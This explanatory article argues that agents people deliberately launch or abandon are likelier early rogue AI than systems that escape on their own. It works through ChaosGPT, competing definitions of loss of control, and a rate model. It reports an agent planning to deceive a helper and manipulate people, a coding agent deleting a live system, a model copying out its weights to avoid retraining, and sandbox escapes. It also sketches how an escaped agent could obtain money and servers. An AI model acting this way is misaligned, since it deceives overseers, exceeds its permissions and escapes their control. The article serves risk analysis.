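# Human-launched autonomous agents as the likeliest early rogue AI

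## What is a human-launched autonomous agent, and when is it rogue?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running in a loop with tools, so that it can plan and take many steps without a person approving each one. Since 2023, people have deliberately given such agents harmful goals. The best-known early case is ChaosGPT, which an anonymous user launched that year with the destruction of humanity among its goals. Criminals have since used agents for more practical purposes. Over the same years, researchers and governments have worried about an AI system escaping its makers' control on its own. One view is that the first AI systems to act harmfully outside effective control will mostly be agents that people launched, and that systems that escape on their own will come later or more rarely. Whether this is right depends partly on evidence and partly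 on what one means by control.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, breaks the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, after which it starts again. Suppose somebody types "sell these forty donated books online for the animal shelter". The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model that sentence and a list of available tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a folder of files. The model can only produce text, so it replies with something like "open this marketplace, search for the first title". The harness runs the search and adds the result to a running record of the task. Then it sends the whole record back to the model, which proposes another step, perhaps listing the book at four pounds. This continues until the model reports that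 the job is complete, the money runs out, or somebody stops the program.

This repetition separates an agent from a chatbot answering a question. An agent can try one marketplace, find that it rejects second-hand goods and go to another without being told to. Repetition can also carry an early mistake forward, because each step builds on the record of earlier ones. Reid and colleagues note that models tend to lose track of their task as that record grows long. The agent's freedom depends largely on how somebody sets up the harness, which can pause for a person's approval at chosen points or approve everything automatically.

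An agent given a harmful goal instead of the charitable one would use the same machinery. The model may refuse, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but such refusals are inconsistent. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install a working copy of a model there. One model refused in 77 of 124 runs, while a smaller model from the same family refused in none of 31.

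### What an agent needs, and who can take it away

An agent needs access to a model, a computer to run its harness, accounts on the services it uses, and money. A third party usually controls at least one of these. An email company can suspend an address, a bank can block a card, and a hosting company can switch off a rented machine. Access to the model matters most, and an agent can have it under two quite different arrangements.

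A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider sells access to it. The harness can run anywhere, but every planning step goes through the provider, which can watch the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call this the most reliable detection point now available, because the strongest models run through a small number of cloud companies. An agent using a hosted model also cannot simply copy that model, because it never holds the file that contains it. When Air and colleagues tested agents running on hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents had to install a different, freely downloadable model on the target server.

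That second sort is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. No provider can cut it off, and further training can strip out its refusals. Cost is not much of a barrier. The larger open-weight model in the same tests took up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre graphics chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller ones needed a single chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 for a month of continuous running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, treats open-weight models as a distinct problem because people can copy and modify them outside any controlled setting, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

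When an open-weight model runs on a rented machine, the company renting out the machine can still shut it down. Outside companies lack this power only when the model, the harness and the hardware are all on premises that the operator controls. The operator is the person or group who launched the agent and supplies its goal, accounts or money. Even a fully local agent needs an internet connection, and normally accounts somewhere, before it can affect anybody else.

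### Three routes to harm outside control

An agent can act harmfully outside control because a person launched it to do so. Air and colleagues identify state-aligned groups and criminals as the people with reasons to launch such agents, for uses such as collecting intelligence and keeping access to computers they have already broken into.

A person may also launch an agent for some harmless purpose and leave it running. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes pursue open-ended requests with considerable freedom, and their users answer to no risk or compliance department. Reid and colleagues observe that these users can approve their own use, whether they have accepted the risk or never thought about it. Supervision can also weaken over time. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described operators who check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, until they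 have handed over decisions they never meant to delegate.

The remaining route is for an AI company's own agent to break its bounds during testing or internal use. The claim about early rogue AI counts both deliberate launches and unattended agents as human-launched, in contrast to these developer incidents. The label fits unattended agents a little awkwardly, because their operators chose to leave them unattended but did not choose the harm.

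### Sorting a case

Three questions sort most cases: who chose the goal, who can stop the agent, and who pays for it.

An agent's goal is often less clear than it looks, because the agent works out its own subgoals from the goal a person gives it. Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* gives the extreme version, in which a system told to fix climate change concludes that people are the obstacle. *Signals in the Noise* reports a smaller case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Because an agent can choose a harmful way to do a task that a person gave it, it helps to ask whether anyone chose the harm, as well as whether anyone chose the task.

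Several parties may be able to stop the same agent, and they may not know about each other. Ending payment can also stop an agent, though not immediately. An agent on a hosted model stops when its prepaid credit runs out, while a copy on a hijacked machine can keep running because the victim pays for the electricity. Who can stop an agent and who pays for it help place it on a scale of how firmly the operator still controls it.

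| Position on the scale | Goal | Who can stop it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | The operator sets it and corrects the agent along the way | The operator, at once | The operator |
| Unattended | The operator set it at launch and no longer follows each step | The operator, on noticing a problem | The operator |
| Abandoned | The operator set it and has since lost interest | The operator in principle; in practice a provider or host | Leftover credit or a forgotten subscription |
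| Beyond recall | The operator's old goal, or whatever the agent has made of it | Not the operator; perhaps a provider, a host or the police | The agent's own takings, or the owners of machines it occupies |

An agent does not have to pass through the positions in order. One that copies itself from machine to machine may go from directed to beyond recall within a few hours of its release, and its operator may intend this.

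The scale measures how much control the launcher still has, not how much damage the agent does. A directed agent that disables a hospital does more harm than a forgotten one that posts spam for a year. The "beyond recall" level in the table also doesn't indicate whether other people can still intervene. In 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different scale that grades loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt, from "deviation" up to a "strict" loss that is severe and lasting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers cases where an AI system is outside everybody's control, and divides them by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

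### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Writers disagree about what "rogue" and the more official term "loss of control" cover, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the field has not settled on a definition. Most of the disagreement is over whose control has to fail.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control strictly, as one or more AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, control is not lost as long as a criminal can stop his own agent, even if his victims can do little about it. Bollinger and colleagues exclude malicious use because they see the AI as a tool in such cases and the person as the threat. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's point of view and count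 only losses that no human intended. Their definition therefore excludes an agent that its operator deliberately built so that nobody, himself included, could stop it, even though it is outside anyone's control. By their summary, the 2025 edition of the international report did allow deliberate design as one cause of loss of control.

The main reason for the strict reading is that the remedies differ. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper about American defence planning, treats a rogue AI as a new class of adversary that might be impossible to deter or threaten. By contrast, police can arrest a person who launches an agent. Mixing the two kinds of case would also make a rise in AI-assisted crime look like evidence that AI systems are escaping their makers' control.

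On the inclusive reading, an agent is rogue if the rest of the world cannot control it, whoever is behind it. Bengio comes close to this. He defines a potentially rogue AI by its behaviour, as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, which is far more harm than today's agents have done. In the scenario he thinks simplest, a person builds one on purpose. Everyday usage is looser. In a forum post, *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity*, an AI can "go rogue" because somebody told it to, because it misread a command, or because it suddenly "snaps". The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) takes a position between these in a *Q&A* (2026), where control is lost when the human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome.

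The inclusive reading makes the most sense from the victim's side, because a person under attack can't use an off switch that a stranger holds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related argument that people can lose control through enough disruption by AI, even if no AI gains control. An agent can be rogue in this way without being misaligned, in the sense of pursuing something other than what its makers or users intend. Uuk and colleagues define alignment relative to a party, so an agent that steals exactly as a thief instructs is aligned with the thief. The distinction between the readings can also break down while an agent is running. Air and colleagues write that once an agent starts copying itself beyond the machines it began on, there is "no single off switch", and this is true however the agent started. Misuse and loss of control can also both be concerns about the same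 model. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urge policymakers not to view Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted access to because of its skill at finding software flaws, solely as a misuse problem.

Whether human-launched agents are the likeliest early rogue AI depends heavily on what "rogue" means. On the inclusive reading, the claim is nearly true by definition, because every harmful agent that someone outside the developer runs on their own hardware counts as rogue from the start, and launching one takes a single person's decision. The claim would be false only if developer incidents outnumbered launches, which seems unlikely when anyone can launch an agent. On the strict reading, the agent must also escape its operator's control, so the claim depends on how often operators lose control of their agents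 compared with how often systems escape their developers, which is an empirical question. Some writers also exclude everything a human intended. For them, an agent launched on purpose that does what its operator wants is never rogue, so the claim is false by definition for those cases. Writers can avoid this ambiguity by stating each time whether the operator has lost control or only everyone else has.

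### Four features claimed for human-launched cases

If human-launched agents are the likeliest early rogue AI, they should differ in four hypothesized ways from the powerful escaped system described in the older literature.

If the hypothesis is right, early cases should show modest capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the abilities a system would need to operate outside anyone's control, including evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and blocking countermeasures. As of February 2026, it found only early signs of these abilities in current systems. A launched agent can do without many of them if its operator makes up for what it lacks. The hypothesis fails if launched agents do things that neither their operators nor other skilled people could have done by other means.

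They should also have a human backer who supplies money, accounts and hardware and restarts them when they break. An agent that keeps covering its own costs after its operator has gone would be evidence against this.

Such agents should leave public traces. Bollinger and colleagues list twelve kinds of trace that uncontrolled AI in general might leave, including transcripts that users share, leaked keys in public code and unexpected connections between machines. They rate round-the-clock activity as low-value evidence because it is easy to mimic. They also warn that outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to local machines. No confirmed incident has yet tested their list.

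Finally, the operators should be identifiable, through a payment, an account or a rented server that leads back to a person whom a court can punish. This feature would most clearly separate a launched agent from the undeterrable adversary described in the defence paper, but it is also the one a careful operator has most reason to conceal.

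## What did ChaosGPT do in 2023?

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that turns OpenAI's language models into agents. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT online on 30 March 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). Six days later, an anonymous user posted a video of an altered version whose first goal was to destroy humanity. It harmed nobody. The case matters mainly because many people had never before seen someone deliberately give an agent a catastrophic goal, and because writers on AI risk kept citing it, sometimes exaggerating it.

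### Auto-GPT and its continuous mode

A user of Auto-GPT supplied a name, a short description and a list of goals. The program then had the model turn the goals into tasks, rank them, carry out the top one and revise the list. It saved notes outside the model to serve as the model's memory. In his newsletter post *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) describes the principle as repeatedly splitting a task that is too big for the model into smaller ones, until the model can do each one directly.

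Auto-GPT ordinarily waited for the user's approval before acting, but continuous mode removed this step. Its developers advised against the mode in the documentation because the program might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. They also wrote that users could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C.

### Two videos and a Twitter account

Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, dates the first video to 5 April 2023. The operator had switched on continuous mode, described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and given it five goals: wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. According to a forum post from mid-April, *ChaosGPT* (2023), a person had written only the name, description and goals, and the model generated everything else.

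ChaosGPT's opening plan, which Futurism reprinted, was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article on the results and work the weapons into a longer strategy. The search turned up a news story about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the program next planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

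Auto-GPT could also start other model instances as helpers. ChaosGPT started one, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and assigned it research on deadly weapons. The helper answered that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT then generated a plan to deceive the helper into dropping its objection, but the plan failed, and the program went back to searching Google by itself. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes how the rest of the session moved from bombs to publicity. The program wrote that getting such a weapon required power, that manipulating people was the way to gain power, and that the manipulation should stay within the law. When Vice first wrote about the project, its only effect on the world had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

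A second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", followed within days. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* quotes the program's output on its main goal: "Destroying humanity might require me to gain more power and resources". The agent therefore made manipulation its top priority. According to Futurism, it reasoned that chaos might be easy to cause but would not advance its final goal, while it already had what it needed for manipulation. It planned to read and answer the comments on its tweets, and to look up manipulation techniques and apply them. The plan also called for concealing its intentions, but the account then posted that the masses are easily swayed and added hashtags about domination and control. On 9 April it began trying to recruit internet personalities.

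The account still gained followers. Vice counted about 2,600 at the time of the second video, and the forum post gives 9,778 on about 14 April. Press coverage probably explains most of the growth, since the account's own attempt at persuasion was to tell a critic that humanity was doomed. Twitter suspended the account on 20 April, fifteen days after the first video, and the updates stopped.

### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4?

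Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT ran on. Futurism linked it to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and IFLScience repeated the phrase "driven by GPT-4". Both relied on the Auto-GPT project's description of itself, which is weak evidence of how one user set up his copy. The Decoder reported more specifically that this version ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, the paid service that lets outside software send requests to the company's models. Know Your Meme's account of the video's description mentions the official API but not a particular model.

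Auto-GPT could use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both hosted models. Its documentation described a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without access to GPT-4 and a more expensive GPT-4-only mode for those who had it. Many people, including Mowshowitz, did not have access to GPT-4 in April 2023. GPT-3.5 is therefore the better-supported answer, though The Decoder may have taken the name from the helper, and nobody has published the operator's settings.

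The uncertainty has affected how researchers retell the story. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, write that a month after GPT-4's release an open-source project "bypassed the AI's safety filters" and turned it into an agent. A survey of model safety, *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), cites them and repeats the claim that ChaosGPT circumvented the AI's safety barriers. Press accounts of the videos don't report this. The operator typed in some goals through the ordinary paid service, and the model followed them. The only safeguard visibly tested was the helper's refusal, which the program failed to overcome. The survey also says that ChaosGPT explored nuclear weapons and tried to communicate with other AIs to harm humanity. This overstates what happened, which was a Google search and a failed request to a helper that the program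 had started itself.

If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 accepted the goal of destroying humanity but refused a much smaller task that served it. That would not be very surprising, because refusals depend on how a request is presented, and a goal written as a character's mission looks more like fiction than a direct request to research weapons does.

### Why it came to nothing

ChaosGPT did little more than use Google and tweet. Vice said that it could do little else, but Futurism and The Decoder both report that it could browse the web, read and write files, communicate with other GPT agents, and run code. An agent that can run code on a machine with an internet connection can in principle do a great deal, but nothing in the coverage suggests that ChaosGPT made serious use of this ability.

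Weak planning explains more of the failure. Splitting a goal into smaller tasks works when the model can tell which ones lead to the goal, and for "destroy humanity" it produced tasks that merely sounded related, such as looking up a big bomb and posting about it. People who gave Auto-GPT ordinary business goals were also getting very little from it, so the harmfulness of the goal was not the main obstacle. Mowshowitz first said Auto-GPT had accomplished nothing so far, then allowed that it had done some useful market research. He said it got distracted or stuck in loops and left work half-finished. Gizmodo quoted Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, who found Auto-GPT good at certain simple, well-defined tasks and unreliable "most of the time" on harder ones.

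Observers disagreed over how deep this weakness went. Mowshowitz discusses the view of Sarah Constantin, another writer on AI, that programs like Auto-GPT were at best a weak imitation of a dangerous agent. She thought a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stay fixed as its picture of the world changes, and she expected neither in the 2020s. Mowshowitz agreed that Auto-GPT lacked stable goals, perhaps fatally, but he expected years of public tinkering with harnesses to supply them. What agents can do has since developed more as he expected than as she did. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that ChaosGPT lacked the ability to make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The agents that Air and colleagues tested in 2026 managed some hacking and some spreading.

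The refusal deprived ChaosGPT of a research assistant but had little other effect. Its dependence on OpenAI did not cause the failure either, but it would have limited a better agent. OpenAI charged for every call, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn quotes, thought large accidental bills were the most immediate danger of such programs. The company could also have closed the operator's account at any point. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that future agents might run on free, open-source models as capable as GPT-4, which would remove both limits.

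### What was staged and what was real

Much of ChaosGPT was theatre. The operator gave the agent a villain's name and description, and the model wrote lines to match. Vice called the result an echo of science fiction and forum posts. The operator also decided what the public saw by recording, titling and uploading the sessions. Neither published list of the agent's tools includes a connection to Twitter, so the operator either added one or copied the tweets across by hand, and it is unclear from the coverage which.

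The loop appears to have been real. In continuous mode, the model's choices led directly to searches and saved files without anyone approving each one. The failures also look unscripted, since someone faking the video would hardly have included the helper's refusal. So ChaosGPT was a real agent with a real, if silly, instruction to do harm, and almost no ability to carry it out. A commenter in the forum thread *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* compared it to the film of an approaching train that is supposed to have sent an audience running from the room in 1895. The commenter added that, unlike a filmed train, an agent of this kind will not always be harmless.

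ChaosGPT falls somewhere between directed and unattended on the scale of operator control. Its operator let it act without approving each step, but recorded what it did and could have ended the session by pressing two keys. It was never rogue on the strict reading of the term. It fits the inclusive reading only loosely, because OpenAI and Twitter could each intervene without the operator's consent, and Twitter did.

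The case matches some of the four features claimed for human-launched agents better than others. ChaosGPT's capability was minimal, and it depended completely on its backer, who provided the computer, the accounts and the money. It left plenty of public traces, but the operator published them to get attention, so they are poor evidence that outsiders can detect launched agents. Vice could identify the operator only as an anonymous programmer, and nobody seems to have named the person since. The operator may still have been traceable, because OpenAI was billing somebody for the calls, and Twitter and YouTube each had an account on file. There is no public sign that anyone with the power to demand those records tried to, and it is not obvious what offence they would have been investigating.

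### How people read it at the time

Mowshowitz was glad that it had happened early. He was certain that people would turn language models into agents, because they had done so within weeks of being able to. On that assumption, holding back in 2023 would only mean that the first agents arrived later and on much stronger models, which he called an "agent overhang". He argued that it was better to have weak agents early, so that the dangers would grow gradually and people would get warnings and chances to correct their mistakes. He also took ChaosGPT as evidence that an AI might want to destroy humanity because humans would tell it to.

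This argument relies on people treating a harmless failure as a warning, but some took it as reassurance. Vice concluded from the second video that there was not much to fear for the moment. Futurism found it refreshing that the program fell so short, though it called the human motives behind the experiment worrying. Mowshowitz saw part of this difficulty. He asked whether anybody would commit in advance to an event that would make them worry, such as an agent that could make a profit on its own.

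In its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published that April, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation that Hendrycks directs, accepted that ChaosGPT could do nothing worse than tweet. But it cited the case as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", meaning that once somebody builds an AI capable of severe harm, one person asking for that harm is enough, however many others would refuse to.

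Hendrycks and colleagues developed the same point two months later. They discuss ChaosGPT in their chapter on malicious use rather than the one on rogue AIs, which covers systems that escape control on their own, although they do call it a rogue AI that somebody created on purpose. They argue that many people may want to release agents. Some will want to cause harm, perhaps after losing their livelihoods to automation. Others will believe that AI should advance without restriction or replace humanity, or will have grown attached to chatbots and want them free. ChaosGPT is good evidence that one person can easily release such an agent, since it appeared within a week of Auto-GPT's release. It is weaker evidence for those motives, because the operator never gave a reason and the videos look most like the work of someone who thought it would be funny or wanted to see what would happen.

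## Why expect people to launch rogue agents before AI systems escape on their own?

The main reason is that an AI system escaping on its own would have to obtain several things that a person who deliberately launches an agent provides at the start: a lasting goal that the system's makers do not share, a way out of their computers, continued access to a model, money, and computing power. Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research made this comparison in May 2026, writing that an AI replicating on its own initiative faces "additional barriers beyond the deliberate-deployment case".

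### What an escaping system would have to find for itself

Of these, the goal may be the hardest for an AI system to acquire. Companies train models to carry out other people's tasks, so a goal of escaping would have to arise as a side effect and then persist. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even though models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried to copy themselves out when experimenters arranged the circumstances. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues conclude that current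 systems may not have a persistent motivation to replicate.

An operator avoids this problem by typing the goal. The harness sends the goal back to the model at every step, so it lasts as long as the loop runs. ChaosGPT showed that an agent with a recorded goal may still pursue it incompetently, but that weakness would affect an escaped system just as badly.

Uuk and colleagues list seven properties that loss-of-control scenarios rely on: agency, self-replication, persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developer did not intend), self-preservation, power-seeking, and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running). A person launching an agent can replace some of these with instructions, such as "stay running" for self-preservation and "get more money and machines" for power-seeking. But instructions cannot supply a skill that the model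 lacks, such as the ability to copy itself.

A launched agent also starts on the open internet, whereas a company's own agent normally starts inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did get out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But staying out is harder, because the model that does the agent's planning remains on its developer's computers. To become independent, the system would have to steal or recreate its own weights and then find hardware able to run them.

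An AI agent may be able to escape without copying the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, puts the size of a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte, and the text files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another at about 50 kilobytes. An agent could copy those files to a new machine in a second and keep using a hosted model from there, but it would have to keep paying for that model or stealing access to it.

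In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an escaped system might keep itself running. It would arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, either paying for it or using the account of someone who hadn't noticed, and then spread by hacking more machines or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin. The system could fail or be detected at any of these steps, whereas a person launching an agent can rent the machines with a credit card.

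Two things weaken the argument. First, the barriers are not independent. A system good enough at hacking to leave a sandbox is probably also good enough to steal an account and take over a server, so the barriers might fall together, fairly suddenly. Second, the launcher's help matters most at the beginning. On the strict reading of "rogue", a launched agent has to outlast its operator's control. It then has a head start, because it keeps a working copy of an open-weight model and whatever funds the operator left, but it must find further money and machines itself, as an escaped system would.

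### How the idea developed

Bengio set out an early version of this argument in May 2023. He reasoned that human-level AI is possible, that computers would then surpass people because they can copy themselves and pool what the copies learn, and that somebody could therefore build a superintelligent system whose goals leave out human welfare. Once the recipe was known, he said, the "fastest route" to such a system would be a person building it with destruction as its explicit goal. At present, few people want mass destruction, and those who do generally lack the means. A public recipe would give them the means, especially if hardware kept getting cheaper and any hacker could add his own instructions to a freely available model.

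Bengio called the unintended routes broader and less well understood. In those, an organisation builds an agent for an ordinary competitive purpose and the agent develops a harmful subgoal. His claim about speed concerned superintelligent systems, so it isn't a direct prediction about the agents of 2026. The reasoning still applies to them, because at any level of capability, someone who deliberately builds a harmful agent doesn't have to wait for a harmful goal to arise by accident.

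Hendrycks and colleagues added a month later that a person could cause mass destruction by releasing a powerful enough agent, without telling it to harm anybody. They also counted recklessness among the dangers, giving the example of a research team that publishes a biological model because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, when every other team would have withheld it.

Later writers have mostly accepted deliberate release as a possibility without putting it first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine control by whether somebody designed or instructed them to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security paper, lists intentional release beside gradual dependence on AI and accidents in automated AI research. It describes one person unleashing a capable agent as enough to cause a loss of control,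 but it uses its strongest language about likelihood for the accident, calling loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems improve AI at full speed. Bengio's emphasis also moved away from deliberate release. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, traces rogue agents to the current direction of AI research and development.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also discusses deliberate release after systems that undermine control themselves. So the literature gives good support to the claims that people could launch rogue agents and that this would be easier than AI systems escaping on their own. That people will do it first is a further inference, which depends on how many people want to.

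### Who would launch one

Money is the most familiar motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an unleashed agent might imitate North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Air and colleagues add that state-aligned groups could use self-spreading agents to evade sanctions. Spies would have a particular use for an agent that can stay inside a network while defenders try to remove it. They would also want to keep it secret, so espionage agents may run for a long time with few cases becoming known.

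Releasing an agent out of curiosity takes less planning. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the creator of a project called Automaton thought it would be cool to make self-replicating agents and release them. Vitalik Buterin, a prominent figure in cryptocurrency, tried without success to talk him out of it. The desire for publicity is hard to separate from curiosity, as ChaosGPT's videos showed, and sometimes from the desire for money. The same post describes Moltbunker, an advertised network on which agents could supposedly copy themselves without any central gatekeeper. It says Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam that will never work, but that a working equivalent is plausible within a year or so.

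Ideology fits the argument best, because it can lead someone to release an agent precisely so that humans lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who they say regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, and the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who has argued that people should not resist succession to AI. But approving of succession in the abstract is very different from releasing an agent to bring it about. They also estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population, but hardly any of those people attempt mass violence. The motives Bengio lists are closer to the causes of actual attacks: anger at injustice, hatred, religious cults and psychotic episodes. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest attachment to chatbots, which is at least partly measurable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's finding that about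 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them would want to set it free.

### Putting rates on the routes

Which route produces the first case depends on the number of agents on each route as well as the barriers they face. A simple model of competing rates combines the two. Let L be the average number of agents launched to do harm that become impossible to recall each month. Let A be the same rate for abandoned agents, which people launched for ordinary purposes and stopped watching, and let E be the rate at which systems escape from their developers. If the rates are steady and the cases independent, the chance that the first case is an agent launched to do harm is L / (L + A + E).

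In a very short stretch of time, the chance of a launched case is L times the length of the stretch, and the chance of any case is L + A + E times that length. So if a case occurs, the chance that it is a launched one is L / (L + A + E). This ratio is the same in every stretch, so it applies to the first case whenever it comes. It is also the share of all cases that launches would produce in the long run.

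The numbers in this example are purely illustrative, and changing them would change the answer a great deal. Suppose people launch 100,000 harmful agents a month and one in a million gets beyond recall. L is then 0.1 a month, or one case every ten months on average. If A and E together come to 0.02 a month, the chance that a launched case comes first is 0.1 / 0.12, or about 83%, and the average wait for a first case of any kind is a little over eight months.

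| Illustrative assumption | L | A + E | Chance that a launched case is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1 | 0.02 | 83% |
| One launch in 100,000 gets beyond recall | 1 | 0.02 | 98% |
| One launch in 10 million does | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% |
| The other two routes are five times as common | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| The other two routes are ten times as common | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |

Nobody knows the success rate per launch to within a factor of ten, and uncertainty of that size lowers the estimate. Someone who thinks rates of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million are equally likely should average the resulting estimates of 98% and 33%, which gives about 66%. This is true even though the starting example's rate, one in a million, is ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher one.

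The result also depends on how one counts abandoned agents. If A is 0.015 and E is 0.005, launches with a harmful purpose still come first 83% of the time, but a person launched the first rogue agent in about 96% of cases. Counting all of these launches makes the claim more likely to be true but less interesting, because it then covers people who meant no harm.

Abandoned agents could be the most common source. People start far more agents for ordinary work than for crime, so even a tiny failure rate could produce a large A. If people started a hundred million ordinary agents a month and one in a billion got away, A would match L in the starting example. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that can copy itself and obtain computing power might leave behind a population of copies that keeps running after its task ends. In a milder example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a user asks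 her agent to make a copy of itself and goes to bed, and the agent rents a server with her account and starts a second instance. Nothing bad happens in that story, but if she stopped paying attention, nobody would be supervising either copy.

Some sceptics think this is the realistic worry and that talk of rogue AI distracts from it. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, the software engineering researcher Karthik Vaidhyanathan imagines an agent assigned to cut a company's computing costs that shuts down systems the company needs, because nobody restricted its permissions. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, goes further in Gulf News and argues that the agents in the July incident "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured sandbox. If he is right, fewer developer incidents belong in E, which favours the view that launches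 come first. But his argument would also exclude launched agents that obey their instructions, so it doesn't help anyone who relies on an inclusive definition of "rogue".

### Would criminals let go?

The assumption of one in a million has a serious problem. Criminals have the strongest everyday reason to launch harmful agents, but they want agents they can control. A thief needs the stolen money to reach his own account. An extortionist must be able to restore the victim's files after payment, or later victims will not pay. Either may need to call off an agent that has broken into the wrong company and drawn police attention. An agent that cannot be called back no longer earns its operator anything, and it may still provide evidence against him.

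However, police can seize the servers a criminal uses to control his software. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a widespread family of malware. In 2021, agencies from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. An operator who has seen such a raid has a reason to want agents that can keep running without instructions. He can build such agents and still be able to send them orders.

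An agent like that counts as directed or unattended only while its operator is free and in touch with it. If the police arrest him, or he loses his passwords or moves on to something else, the agent keeps running and nobody can recall it. This seems the most likely way for ordinary crime to produce a rogue agent in the strict sense, because a criminal wants an agent that other people cannot stop, and bad luck can leave him unable to stop it himself.

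The objection still weakens the argument considerably. A preference for control could easily lower the success rate per launch by a factor of ten, which in the table lowers the chance from 83% to 33%. People who would give up control on purpose, such as believers in AI succession or attention seekers, are presumably far fewer than criminals, and most have less money and skill. L therefore depends on criminals, who seldom want an agent outside their control, and on a much smaller group that does want one but may be unable to produce it.

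### Who has the strongest models

AI companies run many copies of their most capable models in testing before anyone outside can use them. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that involved hundreds of instances, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, and the company later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour. If staying out of reach requires a certain level of skill, developers' systems will reach that level first. Agents that broke out while their developer was still running them can be recalled, but they show that E cannot be zero.

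To represent this head start in the rate model, suppose that only the developers have a capable enough model for six months, that escapes occur at 0.02 a month throughout, and that launches then begin at the rate in the starting example. The chance of no escape during the six months is about 89%. Multiplying that by the 83% chance that a launch comes first once launches begin gives a 74% chance that a launched case comes first overall. A head start of a full year lowers this to 66%. The reduction stays moderate only if escapes are rare. At 0.1 escapes a month, the chance of no escape in the first six months falls to 55%, and the chance that a launch comes first falls to about 27%.

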